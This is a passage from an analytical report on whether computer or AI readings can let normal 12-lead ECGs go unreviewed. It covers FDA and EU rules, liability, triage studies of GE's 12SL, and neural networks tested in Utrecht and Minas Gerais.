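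Clearing normal ECGs also lacks the urgency that justifies letting a defibrillator act without review. Nobody else can read the rhythm in time, so a defibrillator that misses 5% of cases is far better than none. A normal 12-lead ECG can wait, so software that clears it should be compared with the cardiologist who would otherwise have read it. The software's mistakes would also be harder to discover. An AED soon checks again and an ICD stores its episodes for the clinic, but nobody goes back to a cleared ECG unless something else goes wrong.

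### What US rules allow

The FDA places AEDs in class III, the most strictly controlled of its three classes of medical device, so each model needs premarket approval. The FDA justified this in *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval for Automated External Defibrillator Systems* (2015) on the grounds that AEDs sustain life and that recalls had exposed problems in their design and manufacture. Critics argued that the requirement would raise prices and make AEDs scarcer. The FDA replied that under the less strict process it did not generally inspect factories before clearing a device, and that manufacturers had not had to report many of the design changes that later led to recalls.

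ECG machines and most ECG software are in class II. Makers usually obtain clearance by showing that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The class covers ordinary electrocardiographs (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), consumer ECG apps, and a newer category called cardiovascular machine learning-based notification software. In April, the FDA (2026) cleared an Anumana program in this newer category that checks 12-lead ECGs for signs of cardiac amyloidosis, a build-up of abnormal protein in the heart.

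The maker's statement of intended use matters more than the class, because it describes what the FDA has cleared the product to do. The statements for recent products leave the diagnosis to a clinician:

- The amyloidosis program is not for stand-alone diagnosis, according to Innolitics' *ECG-AI Cardiac Amyloidosis (CA) 12-Lead Algorithm (1040)*.
- A related program looks for weak pumping of the heart. Innolitics' *ECG-AI Low Ejection Fraction (LEF) 12-Lead algorithm (1010)* adds that a negative result should not rule out further tests in a patient at high risk.
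- DeepRhythmAI, which analyses recordings with one or two leads, offers doctors its results "on an advisory basis only", as its record on Innolitics puts it.
- HeartBeam's portable recorder does no cardiac analysis of its own. Innolitics' *HeartBeam AIMIGo with 12-L ECG Synthesis Software System* specifies manual interpretation by a physician or other health professional.

Marketing can make ECG software sound more independent than it is. *AccurKardia Secures FDA Clearance for AccurECG Analysis System*, published in the trade magazine DAIC in January 2026, describes the newly cleared product as a platform for fully automated ECG interpretation. "Fully automated" describes how the software produces its interpretation and doesn't establish that a hospital may file the result unread. No product appears to have FDA authorisation to issue final 12-lead reports without review.

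Class II status does not rule out ECG software that acts without review. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a class II device that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, to give a result that no clinician has to interpret. IDx-DR has a narrow task and few outputs, and it can reject a poor image, though its patients could safely have waited for a specialist. The maker of an ECG program could seek similar authorisation but would have to provide evidence for that specific use.

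The FDA mainly regulates device makers, not medical practice. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets practitioners use a lawfully marketed device outside its stated purpose. A hospital that filed the software's draft ECG reports marked normal without review would therefore not necessarily break device law, but it would be using the software in a way the maker had not tested or recommended.

### What European rules allow

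The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) classifies diagnostic software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. Under Rule 11 of Annex VIII, software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if the decision could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. A missed heart attack can kill, so on a literal reading, software that clears ECGs belongs in class III. Rule 22 also places automated external defibrillators (AEDs) in class III.

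These rules do not require a doctor to issue the final report. In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. No equivalent for 12-lead ECGs appears to be on the European market.

The EU's AI Act (2024/1689) adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Article 14 requires makers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The oversight has to match the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. The article explicitly requires people to confirm individual results only for certain biometric identification systems, so a hospital might satisfy Article 14 by auditing samples of the ECGs the software cleared and keeping the power to switch it off.

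No court has ruled on that interpretation of the Act, because the duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted set the start date at 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

### Payment

Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, pays separately for recording an ECG and interpreting it. For hospital patients, federal regulations (42 CFR 415.102) allow doctors to charge only for services they personally provide. Medicare's claims manual distinguishes a full "interpretation and report" from a brief review, which earns no separate fee. If software cleared an ECG without a doctor's review, no doctor could charge for reading it. The rules don't forbid this, but the doctors whose support a hospital would need could lose income.

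Payment rules can change once regulators authorise a product. US billing code 92229 now covers automated analysis of retinal photographs at the point of care. No equivalent code appears to exist for software that clears a 12-lead ECG without review. Where hospitals have fixed budgets, as in many public health systems, nobody would lose a fee if a doctor didn't read the ECG.

### Who is liable for a miss

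No court appears to have ruled on who is liable when software clears an ECG, nobody reads it and the patient is harmed. A court would have to apply general law on negligence and defective products.

Today a doctor who signs a software draft takes responsibility for it. A US court would ask whether the doctor had shown the care expected of a competent colleague, and relying on the software's "normal" reading would be a weak defence when professional bodies advise against relying on unchecked readings. If a hospital decided that no doctor need look, a claim would more naturally be made against the hospital for adopting that policy. The same professional advice would weaken the hospital's defence, as would the software's manual if the maker, like GE, requires a physician's review. The maker could argue that the hospital had ignored its instructions, but not if the maker had sold the software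 specifically to clear ECGs without review.

In the United States, a maker's liability also depends on how its product reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims that a device was unsafe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had denied that protection to a device cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. Most ECG software is cleared this way, so its makers are less protected than makers of AEDs with premarket approval.

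In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, so a patient harmed by a defective ECG program can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The patient still has to show that the program was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A court may presume either of these if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. A program is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so a single missed heart attack would not automatically prove a defect.

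## Can a "normal" computer reading wait in the emergency department?

Emergency departments record many ECGs at triage, the brief assessment that determines how soon a new patient sees a doctor. Current guidelines allow 10 minutes from first medical contact to record an ECG and decide whether it shows a STEMI, according to *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*. A technician therefore carries each tracing to an emergency doctor, who stops other work to look at it. By then the software has printed a reading, and if it is "normal", the tracing could wait until the doctor sees the patient. A doctor would still read every ECG, but in a crowded department this deferral can last hours.

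*A prospective analysis of time to screen protocol ECGs* (Villarroel, Houghton and colleagues, 2021) found that triage ECGs interrupted doctors an average of 14.6 times a day at one hospital, and that technicians needed a median of 2.8 minutes to get each one checked. Few of these tracings show a STEMI. In *The utility of the triage electrocardiogram* (2018), Noll and colleagues reviewed 538 triage ECGs from eight days at a Detroit hospital and found no STEMIs, though 16 of the patients turned out to have an NSTEMI, a heart attack without the ST elevation that defines a STEMI. The hospital diagnosed about 50 STEMIs a year, and the researchers put the charges for finding each one at $54,295, or about 434 ECGs at $125 each.

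### Studies that favour waiting

Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, collected 855 triage ECGs over 16 weeks at the University of North Carolina. GE's 12SL program labelled 222 of them (26%) normal. Cardiologists disagreed with 13 of these labels, so the researchers showed those 13 tracings to two emergency doctors who did not know the purpose of the study. One doctor would have changed one patient's care, with the instruction "bed immediately". That patient went home and had a normal stress test the next day, according to *Triage ECGs*, a review of the study on the emergency medicine blog REBEL EM. The researchers calculated a negative predictive value of 99% (95% confidence interval 97% to 99%).

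The sample was too small to support firm conclusions. According to REBEL EM, the researchers needed 379 normal ECGs for the precision they wanted, and the study included only five STEMIs. Even if the software flagged all five, the true share of STEMIs it labels normal could be as high as 45%.

*Validity of Computer-interpreted “Normal” and “Otherwise Normal” ECG*, the largest of these studies, found no STEMI or acute coronary syndrome in patients whose ECGs 12SL had given either label. Deutsch and colleagues included 2,275 patients at a Massachusetts hospital. The program labeled 1,170 of their ECGs normal and 1,105 "otherwise normal", which means the only unusual finding was something like a slow heartbeat. The NPV for STEMI was 100%, with a cautious lower confidence limit of 99.6% (the rule of three would put it near 99.9%). Cardiologists disagreed with 74 labels (3.3%) and called at least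 61 of those ECGs borderline or abnormal, but none a STEMI. The patients were at low risk, with a median age of 47, and the hospital admitted only 1.4% of them. Nine left before a doctor saw them.

Cardiologists disagreed with the software far more often in a study by Winters, Dhillon and colleagues (2022), *Emergent cardiac outcomes in patients with normal electrocardiograms in the emergency department*. The study reviewed the records of 989 patients whose ECGs the software had read as normal. Cardiologists had changed 184 of these readings, and 60 of the changes (6.1% of all the ECGs) were potentially significant. Most concerned the ST segment or T wave. Ten suggested ischaemia and three were long QT intervals.

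The main outcome was emergency catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads a tube into the coronary arteries to find and open a blockage. No patient had one within four hours of arrival. According to the podcast Emergency Medical Minute, one patient later received stents in an old bypass graft and another had bypass surgery. Winters and colleagues concluded that looking at the ECGs immediately would not have changed what happened to these patients in the emergency department. But emergency catheterisation is a weak test of the software because it happens only when a doctor suspects a blockage, so a heart attack that both the program and the doctors missed would not have counted.

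Langlois-Carbonneau, Dufresne and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and accuracy of the computer interpretation of normal ECGs at triage*, recorded what emergency doctors at a Quebec hospital did with 1,051 ECGs that a computer had labelled normal. Cardiologists who read the tracings later agreed with 98.7% of the labels. Three patients (0.29%) had relevant changes of care. Doctors sent two for emergency catheterisation and moved the third to the resuscitation area, with imaging of the coronary arteries the next day. The researchers found this rate reassuring, though it amounts to about one in every 350 patients with a normal label.

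None of these four teams asked doctors to stop looking at normal ECGs, so none of them measured what a delay would do.

A much smaller study reached the opposite conclusion. In *Can an ECG performed during emergency department triage and interpreted as normal* (Tabner, Jones and colleagues, 2021), two emergency doctors read 40 computer-normal ECGs from patients without chest pain at the Royal Derby Hospital in England. At least one doctor wanted to change the patient's care at triage for 48% of the tracings, which gives an NPV of only 53%. The researchers advised hospitals to keep showing every triage ECG to a doctor immediately. However, both doctors wanted a change in only 13% of cases, and their agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.17). A request to look at old ECGs counted as a change, and the researchers did not link the readings to patient outcomes. The study is therefore weaker evidence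 that the software misses emergencies than that doctors disagree about tracings from patients they haven't met.

### Heart attacks with a normal label

Whereas the studies above looked for heart attacks among ECGs labelled normal, McLaren, Meyers, Smith and Chartier started with heart attacks and checked how the software had labelled the ECGs. *Computer-Interpreted ECGs Sometimes Miss Acute Coronary Occlusion*, by Kusterbeck, reports that they reviewed all 536 patients whom two city teaching hospitals sent from the emergency department for catheterisation as suspected STEMIs between 2016 and 2022. Cardiologists found and treated the artery responsible in 394 of them. McLaren reports that the software had labelled the first ECG "normal" or "otherwise normal" in 16 of the 394 (4.1%). With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 6.5%.

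Emergency doctors recognised six of the 16 heart attacks straight away. Those six patients reached catheterisation an average of 80 minutes after arrival, compared with 238 minutes for the other ten. Recognition can't explain the whole gap, since doctors probably spotted the clearer cases, and some of the other tracings may have become abnormal only later. McLaren considers 4.1% an underestimate because the study left out patients admitted with an NSTEMI, whose ECG changes are often subtler.

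The critics have also collected individual cases. *A middle-aged woman with chest pain and a “normal” ECG in triage*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, shows how deferring a doctor's review could cause harm. The 12SL program reported a slow heartbeat and an otherwise normal ECG, and nobody showed the tracing to a doctor. One of the woman's main coronary arteries was completely blocked, and she collapsed in triage with ventricular fibrillation. Staff resuscitated her, and she survived without brain damage. The blog now has more than 50 cases of blocked arteries in which the computer reading was normal. They prove that such misses happen, but a collection of striking cases from many hospitals can't show how often.

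### The cardiologist's reading or the patient's outcome?

Much of the argument is about what should count as an error. Hughes and colleagues counted a normal label as wrong only if a cardiologist disagreed with it first, so they did not count mistakes the cardiologist also made.

One patient in McLaren's account had two ECGs before catheterisation, and the software and the cardiologist read both as normal, although an artery at the front of the heart was completely blocked. The patient's troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, later rose above 50,000 (normal was 26 or less). A comparison that used the cardiologist's reading as the standard would count the software as correct for this patient.

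In *Chest pain and computer 'normal' ECG. Wait for troponin?*, McLaren uses a similar case from the Quebec study to argue that the patient's outcome should be the reference standard. A 68-year-old woman came in with chest pain and a computer-normal ECG. The emergency doctor noticed some ST elevation but no opposing changes. The hospital arranged emergency catheterisation when her troponin came back positive, and her final diagnosis was STEMI. A cardiologist who knew none of this read the first ECG as normal. Langlois-Carbonneau and colleagues consider the diagnosis debatable because that ECG did not meet the STEMI criteria. McLaren and Smith reply that the state of the artery matters more than whether the ECG met the criteria.

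The critics are right that a cardiologist's reading is an imperfect standard, because a patient with a blocked artery needs treatment however the tracing is read. But outcome is also an imperfect standard for a program that sees only the ECG, since some heart attacks leave the first tracing normal. To decide whether an ECG can wait, a hospital needs to know how often an immediate look by its own doctors would have led to earlier treatment. The closest figure is McLaren's six patients out of 16. The woman in Quebec may not be an example, since a doctor did look at her ECG promptly and the hospital still waited for the blood test.

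Waiting for the blood test is also risky. In another case from the same article, a 50-year-old had an ECG after an hour of chest pain, and the computer read it as normal. The first troponin was 6, well within the normal range. An emergency doctor saw the tracing immediately, suspected a blockage and sent the patient for catheterisation, which showed an artery 99% blocked. The next troponin was 4,000. According to Smith, the first troponin is negative in about a quarter of STEMIs.

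Holmes, Winters and Bing (2022), in *In response to "Emergency physicians should interpret every triage ECG"*, defend deferral by arguing that interruptions also do harm. They cite evidence that interruptions lead to a substantial number of medical errors, and that a triage ECG takes the doctor away from another medical task 74% of the time. They also regard large groups of consecutive patients as better evidence than individual cases. That is a fair reply to the blog, but less so to McLaren's study, which covered every suspected STEMI sent for catheterisation over seven years. The harm from interruptions is plausible, but nobody in this dispute has measured how many errors a hospital would avoid by leaving normal ECGs until later.

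### What happens in 10,000 triage ECGs

The two sets of findings are compatible. Suppose that 0.57% of 10,000 triage ECGs come from patients with a STEMI, the rate REBEL EM gives for the North Carolina study. Suppose also that the software labels 26% of all the ECGs normal, as it did in that study, and 4.1% of the STEMI ECGs normal, as in McLaren's study.

| | STEMI | No STEMI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
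| Labelled normal | 2 | 2,598 | 2,600 |
| Not labelled normal | 55 | 7,345 | 7,400 |
| Total | 57 | 9,943 | 10,000 |

The NPV is 2,598 out of 2,600, or 99.9%, although the software labels one STEMI in 25 normal. (The example slightly overstates the misses, because McLaren's 4.1% includes "otherwise normal" labels and the 2,600 does not.)

A program that labeled 2,600 ECGs normal at random would mislabel about 15 of the 57 STEMIs and still have an NPV of 99.4%. The software mislabeled only 2, a large improvement that is barely visible in the rise in NPV from 99.4% to 99.9%.

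The example also explains why the reassuring studies found so little. At these rates, 222 normal ECGs would include about 0.2 STEMIs, so Hughes and colleagues had little chance of finding one. Deutsch and colleagues counted both kinds of label, which together made up about 40% of triage ECGs at their hospital. Their 2,275 patients should have included about 1.3 STEMIs, and a study of that size would find none roughly a quarter of the time. Their result therefore doesn't contradict McLaren's. Smith overstated the risk when he wrote in *Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as "Normal"*, on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, that there was a good chance the software missed 3% of significant abnormalities. The 3% comes from the bottom of the North Carolina study's confidence interval and is the share of normal labels that would be wrong, not the share of abnormalities missed. It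 is close to the worst value consistent with the data, and the larger studies make it unlikely for STEMI.

Counting only STEMIs leaves out other patients who may need the same urgent treatment. An occlusion heart attack can occur without enough ST elevation to meet the STEMI criteria, and *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* puts the share of occlusions that the criteria detect at just over 40%. By that figure, for the 57 patients with a STEMI, there would be about 80 more with a blocked artery but no STEMI on the ECG. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* (2025) gives a lower ratio, at least 170,000 such heart attacks a year in the United States to 300,000 STEMIs, which implies about 32 more patients. Nobody knows how many of them would get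 a normal label. If 8% did, which is the share of all heart attacks that had a normal first ECG in the study of 391,208 patients, the software would miss another three to six people, and the NPV would still be at least 99.7%.

The case for waiting also depends on how much work the extra looks involve. If doctors recognise six of every 16 STEMIs that the computer labels normal, they would have to look at about 3,000 ECGs with that label to recognise one. According to a comment published with McLaren's account, trained doctors can spot most such heart attacks in under five seconds. Looking at 3,000 ECGs would then take about four hours of doctors' time and, at 2.8 minutes each, 140 hours of technicians' time. Each look could also break a doctor's concentration. If the three patients in Quebec are typical, looking would change care once for every 350 ECGs. But that count includes the woman whose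 catheterisation followed a blood test, so it probably overstates the benefit.

A short wait seems defensible for most patients whose ECGs are labelled normal. It is much harder to defend for someone with continuing chest pain who could sit in the waiting room for hours, because a blocked artery destroys heart muscle in that time. A department could keep showing doctors the ECGs labelled normal from patients with chest pain and let the rest wait. In Massachusetts, 42% of the ECGs with a reassuring label were recorded for reasons other than chest pain, so this would avoid many of the interruptions. It would also carry some risk, because heart attacks can cause breathlessness or nausea without chest pain. Of these studies, only the small one from Derby was restricted to patients without chest pain, and it had no information on outcomes.

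### Would a newer network make waiting safer?

The evidence so far comes mostly from 12SL, a rule-based program whose criteria look for STEMI. The Slovak company Powerful Medical has trained a deep neural network, known as the Queen of Hearts, to detect occlusion heart attacks directly. In *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”*, Smith, Meyers and colleagues tested it on 42 patients who had a proven occlusion heart attack and at least one ECG that conventional software had labelled "normal" or "otherwise normal". In 37 of the patients, this was the first ECG. The network recognised an occlusion in 29 of those 37 (78%) and ruled one out with high confidence in six. The conventional software had labelled four ECGs normal even though they met the ordinary STEMI criteria, which it was designed to detect.

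The choice of cases favours the network. Most came from Smith's blog, where they appeared because they were instructive, and 11 came from a co-author who had worked as an ECG technician. A patient qualified only if Smith had recognised the heart attack on an ECG labelled normal. The study therefore excludes every occlusion he could not see, and the 78% is the share of heart attacks recognised by one expert that the network also detected. The researchers did remove 17 cases that the company had used in training. Smith, Meyers and a third author own shares in Powerful Medical, and two of the three work there.

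The network did worse on the four patients McLaren chose to illustrate the Toronto doctor's own study. It recognised the heart attack on the first ECG in two of them, and only on a repeat ECG an hour later in a third. It missed the fourth patient's heart attack on both ECGs. Four patients are too few for an estimate, but these results are a reason not to expect 78% everywhere.

Every patient in the 2025 study had a heart attack, so the study can't show how often the network would raise a false alarm on an ECG that the older software had correctly called normal. In an earlier test cited in the same paper, the network detected 66% of occlusion heart attacks at a setting that gave false alarms in 2.3% of other patients. If that rate also held for the 2,600 normal ECGs in the example, the network would send about 60 of them to a doctor and let the others wait. *Artificial Intelligence in Acute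 Coronary Syndromes* describes an AI model that detected about 81% of occlusions with false alarms in fewer than 10% of other patients. At 10%, a doctor would have to look at 260 of the normal ECGs, a tenth of the present number. Using a network as a second check on normal labels could therefore still spare doctors most of the interruptions, if its false alarm rate on those ECGs is as low as in other patients.

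A network might also replace the older program. Dr. Smith's ECG Blog reports a comparison of Cardiologs' network with a conventional program, Veritas, on 1,473 emergency ECGs. Veritas labeled 364 ECGs normal and missed five emergencies among them. The network labeled 493 normal and missed two. The difference between five and two could easily be due to chance.

Ruling out every kind of heart attack from the ECG alone is much harder. *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm* tested a network on 5,031 patients, about a fifth of whom had a heart attack. The network ruled out a heart attack in only 706 patients (14%), and 23 of them were having one, for an NPV of 96.7%. All 23 had an NSTEMI, and in 13 the cause was a mismatch between the heart's oxygen supply and demand, which doctors usually treat differently from a sudden blockage. In a second group of 7,565 patients,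 the network ruled out a heart attack in 19%, with an NPV of 97.6%. These NPVs are lower than 12SL's 99% to 100% largely because the network had to exclude a far more common condition. The network would also let a smaller share of ECGs wait than 12SL did in North Carolina or Massachusetts.

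## Can AI clear normal ECGs in wards and telehealth services?

Outside the emergency department, a normal ECG seldom interrupts anyone, because it waits in a queue for a cardiologist to read later. Letting it wait longer saves no work. To save work, a service would have to clear it without a cardiologist's review. Research groups in Utrecht, the Netherlands, and Minas Gerais, Brazil, have built neural networks for this purpose. Both groups tested their networks on routine recordings without showing doctors the results.

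### DELTAnet in Utrecht

At University Medical Center Utrecht, a cardiologist or cardiology trainee reads every ECG from the other departments within 24 hours. *Automatic triage of twelve-lead electrocardiograms using deep convolutional neural networks* (van de Leur, van Sleuwen and colleagues, 2023) describes DELTAnet, a network tested there that sorts ECGs by how soon a cardiologist should be consulted. The researchers trained it on 336,835 ECGs from 142,040 patients, after converting the doctors' reports on those ECGs into four urgency classes. Under their plan, nobody would review an ECG classified as normal, and one classified as acute would prompt an immediate consultation.

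The test covered adults who had an ECG in October 2019 in the emergency room, at a pre-operative check, or in a ward or clinic outside cardiology. The researchers excluded 48 of the 1,061 eligible patients because their recordings were of poor quality, leaving 1,013. Their median age was 64, and about half had a history of cardiovascular disease. The table shows what happened to the patients in each DELTAnet class.

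| DELTAnet's class | Priority of consultation | Patients | Cardiologist consulted | Care changed after the ECG | Final diagnosis of heart disease | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None needed | 529 (52%) | 15% | 6% | 5% | 0.6% |
| Abnormal, not acute | Low | 373 (37%) | 31% | 19% | 52% | 2% |
| Abnormal, subacute | Moderate | 29 (3%) | 66% | 59% | 83% | 0% |
| Abnormal, acute | High | 82 (8%) | 66% | 57% | 65% | 12% |

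The researchers judged each label against the patient's final clinical diagnosis, using blood tests and images of the coronary arteries to decide whether ST changes were acute. Of the 529 patients labelled normal, 57 (11%) had an abnormality that was not acute. The most common were non-specific ST changes (21 patients), incomplete right bundle branch block, a minor conduction fault (9), and other conduction delays (7).

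Many of these 57 labels are probably matters of opinion, since doctors often disagree about minor ST changes. Others could matter over months or years, such as the signs of earlier ischaemia in six patients and the thickened left ventricle in four. Clearing those ECGs would do no harm if the hospital already knew about the condition, but it could delay a first diagnosis. The paper reports that DELTAnet called 7.7% of non-acute abnormalities normal, though its counts imply about 13%.

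DELTAnet did much better than GE's 12SL on serious conditions. It placed two patients with an acute or subacute diagnosis in too low a class, while 12SL did so for 17, including six with a long QT interval and two with a high-degree AV block. DELTAnet's two patients had unstable angina (chest pain from a narrowed coronary artery) and a very long QT interval, respectively. It labelled both "abnormal, not acute", so a cardiologist would still have read their ECGs, only later. The comparison favours DELTAnet somewhat, because it had learned these four classes from the same hospital's reports, while the researchers had to translate 12SL's statements into them.

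### Did DELTAnet miss anything important?

Van de Leur and colleagues report that DELTAnet missed no ECG that required a change in care or a referral to a cardiologist, and conclude that it is safe to use. Yet 34 patients in the normal group had their care changed. Fifteen had further tests or moved to a cardiology ward, 14 had a change of medicine, and five had a procedure such as opening a coronary artery or fitting a pacemaker. The researchers do not count these as misses because the doctors had called a cardiologist about the patient's symptoms or history, and would presumably have done so whatever the ECG label was.

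This is a reasonable argument, but the study could not test it. The doctors never saw DELTAnet's output, so nobody knows whether a "normal" label would have made them less likely to call. The title describes the work as a "first implementation study", but the hospital had not implemented DELTAnet, and cardiologists still read every ECG.

One of the 34 had an acute coronary syndrome without clear ECG changes. The researchers' definition of an acute ECG required changes on the tracing, so they did not count this patient as a DELTAnet error. That is mostly fair for judging whether the ECG could go unreviewed, since a cardiologist would probably have called it normal too. But it understates the patient's risk, because a doctor who took "normal, no action needed" to mean "no heart attack" would have been wrong.

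Finding no important misses among 529 ECGs labelled normal also doesn't rule out a small miss rate. By the rule of three, up to about 0.6% of ECGs labelled normal could still have an important abnormality. The hospital would clear about 6,300 such ECGs a year, so up to about 36 patients a year could be affected. If the patient with the acute coronary syndrome counts as a miss, the observed rate is 0.2% and the upper limit is about 1%.

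Few patients in the study were seriously ill. Based on the published percentages, about 23 had an acute final diagnosis and about 38 a subacute one. DELTAnet labelled none of their ECGs normal, but with so few patients, the true share it would label normal could be as high as 13% for acute conditions, or 5% for the two groups together.

Changing the reference standard also changed the results. In an earlier test, a panel of specialists who saw only the ECGs decided which were acute, and DELTAnet detected 79% of those. In the 2023 study, where the standard also took blood tests and earlier ECGs into account, it detected 96%. Van de Leur and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new standard, under which many ECGs that had looked acute to the panel no longer counted as acute. The higher figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know who needed urgent treatment than to one that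 wants to know how often DELTAnet would miss an ECG that a cardiologist would want to see.

Three features of the study would need attention before a hospital relied on it:

- The doctors who read the ECGs decided which recordings were too poor to use. If nobody reads an ECG, software has to make that decision as well.
- The researchers ordered no extra tests, and they acknowledge that some heart attacks could have gone completely unnoticed. No consultation was recorded for 450 of the 529 patients labelled normal.
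- Only each patient's first ECG counted. Doctors often repeat an ECG to look for a change, and DELTAnet cannot compare two recordings.

### Normal ECGs in Minas Gerais

The telehealth network in Minas Gerais has more to gain from having AI clear normal ECGs. *CODE-II* reports that cardiologists there now write more than 8,000 ECG reports a day. Of 2.7 million ECGs recorded from 2019 to 2022, cardiologists called 49.9% normal, and health workers had marked 73% of the requests as elective.

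Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *AI-ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large-Scale Telehealth Network*, describe a model whose only task is to score each ECG from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be normal. They developed it on 2,933,600 ECGs labelled by the service's cardiologists. They then tested it on 8,933 past ECGs on which at least two cardiologists agreed, and ran a silent evaluation on 10,369 new ones in the live reporting system.

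The study used two cut-offs for the score. The strict one was meant to keep precision at 95% or more, so that at most one in 20 ECGs called normal would be abnormal. The other gave the best F1 score, which balances precision against the share of normal ECGs found. The abstract reports a precision of 96.8% for the strict cut-off and an F1 of 0.483 for the other.

The F1 figure cannot be right if most of the service's ECGs are normal, as the same abstract states. If a share *p* of the ECGs is normal, a program that called every ECG normal would have a precision of *p* and would find all the normal ones. Its F1 would be 2*p*/(1 + *p*), or 0.67 if half the ECGs were normal. The best cut-off must do at least as well, so a best F1 of 0.483 would be possible only if fewer than 32% of the ECGs were normal.

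The most likely explanation is that 0.483 is the cut-off itself. A longer abstract of the same work places 0.968 and 0.483 directly after the names of the two cut-offs, and gives an average of about 0.8 for the results at the second. If so, 0.968 is probably a cut-off too, and all we know about precision at the strict setting is that it met the 95% target on the past ECGs.

A cardiologist would call about 64 of 2,000 cleared ECGs abnormal if the precision is 96.8%, and about 100 if it is 95%. Some of those calls would be the cardiologist's errors. Even in the carefully checked test set that accompanies *CODE-II*, the cardiologists gave identical sets of labels to only 74% of ECGs.

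We don't know how dangerous the 64 or 100 errors would be, because Ribeiro and colleagues do not break them down in their abstract. They could all be trivial ST changes, or they could include heart attacks and complete heart block. Utrecht's errors were mostly minor, but that may not be true in Brazil, where some states have high rates of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart's conduction system. A conduction fault that a Dutch doctor might ignore could be the first sign of Chagas in a Brazilian patient.

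A false "normal" would also be harder to correct in Brazil. In Utrecht, hospital doctors could call a cardiologist, and did so for 79 of the patients labelled normal. In the Brazilian network, 85% of the ECG machines are in primary care, according to Paixão and colleagues. A nursing technician typically records the ECG, and the cardiologist's report may be the only specialist opinion the patient gets.

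### How much reading would clearing save?

The share of ECGs that can go unreviewed depends on how many normal ones the network recognises at a cut-off strict enough to be safe. If *p* is the share of ECGs that are normal, *r* the share of those that the network recognises and *q* its precision, the service can clear *pr*/*q* of its ECGs. The abstract does not give *r* for the strict cut-off. The table uses three possible values of *r* for a service with 8,000 ECGs a day, half of them normal, at a precision of 96.8%.

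| Normal ECGs recognised | ECGs cleared per day | Share of all ECGs | Abnormal ECGs cleared per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1,653 | 21% | 53 |
| 60% | 2,479 | 31% | 79 |
| 80% | 3,306 | 41% | 106 |

In the middle row, nearly 29,000 abnormal ECGs would go unread each year, or about 46,000 at a precision of 95%. A service might accept that if almost all the abnormalities were minor, but even if only one in 100 were serious, it would clear several hundred ECGs with serious abnormalities a year.

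The cut-off makes a large difference, and one that balances the two kinds of error is unsuitable for clearing normal ECGs. *CODE-II* reports results for a later network from the same group that recognises 66 findings, including "normal". At the cut-off with the best F1, it recognised 97% of the normal ECGs in the test set but also called 21% of the abnormal ones normal. About 1,050 of the roughly 4,340 ECGs it called normal were abnormal, or 24%. The test set contains extra examples of rare abnormalities, and only 40% of its ECGs are normal. With the same error rates in a service where half the ECGs are normal, 18% of the cleared ECGs would still be abnormal.

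Precision would also change if a hospital used the Brazilian network. At 95% precision, there are 19 correct normal labels for every wrong one. If only 30% of a hospital's ECGs were normal, and the network's error rates on normal and abnormal ECGs stayed the same, there would be about eight correct normal labels for every wrong one, a precision of 89%. Normal ECGs made up about 37% of the Belo Horizonte sample, so the share can differ a good deal even within Minas Gerais.

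The share of ECGs cleared overstates the reading time saved, because normal ECGs are usually the quickest to read. If an abnormal ECG takes twice as long as a normal one, the service in the middle row of the table would clear 31% of its ECGs but save about 21% of its reading time. In Utrecht, clearing 52% would save about 35%. These savings are still useful, and would add to the time readers already save by starting from a computer's draft.

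The Brazilian service is already fast, so the main benefit would be to free cardiologists' time. If they no longer had to read 2,500 normal ECGs a day, they could cover more towns or spend longer on difficult tracings. Whether that would prevent more harm than the missed abnormalities would cause depends on how the service used the time, which neither group has studied.

### Does any service do this yet?

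No service appears to let AI clear 12-lead ECGs without a human reading them. The version of *CODE-II* published in May 2026 reports that every ECG in the Minas Gerais network still goes to a cardiologist, and describes automatically identifying normal tracings as a possible use of AI models. In February 2026, the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG, 2026) registered a program that recognises the 66 findings. The registration mentions letting specialists concentrate on abnormal ECGs and detecting doctors' errors, but it doesn't show that the service has used the program for either purpose.

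Detecting errors may be the easier of the two uses to introduce. The network could read each ECG after the cardiologist and flag it for a second look if the two disagreed. That would add a little work, and a mistake by the network would take up a few minutes of a cardiologist's time. The service would also learn, case by case, which ECGs the network would have cleared wrongly.

The group's planned trial also keeps cardiologists reading the ECGs. Federal University of Minas Gerais' *Evaluation of Clinical Intelligence Support to Reduce Errors in Normal ECGs (PRECISE-ECG)* describes a randomised comparison of specialists reading with and without a network that suggests whether an ECG is normal. The researchers plan to include 710 routine ECGs, and a panel of three specialists will decide the correct answer for each. The main outcome is the precision of the final "normal" label. The researchers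 will also count major abnormalities wrongly called normal and measure how long each normal ECG takes to read.

The trial was due to run in October 2025, according to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah (2025). Copies from 2026 still list it as not yet recruiting, but the entry dates from September 2025, so the trial may have started without an update. No results appear to be public.

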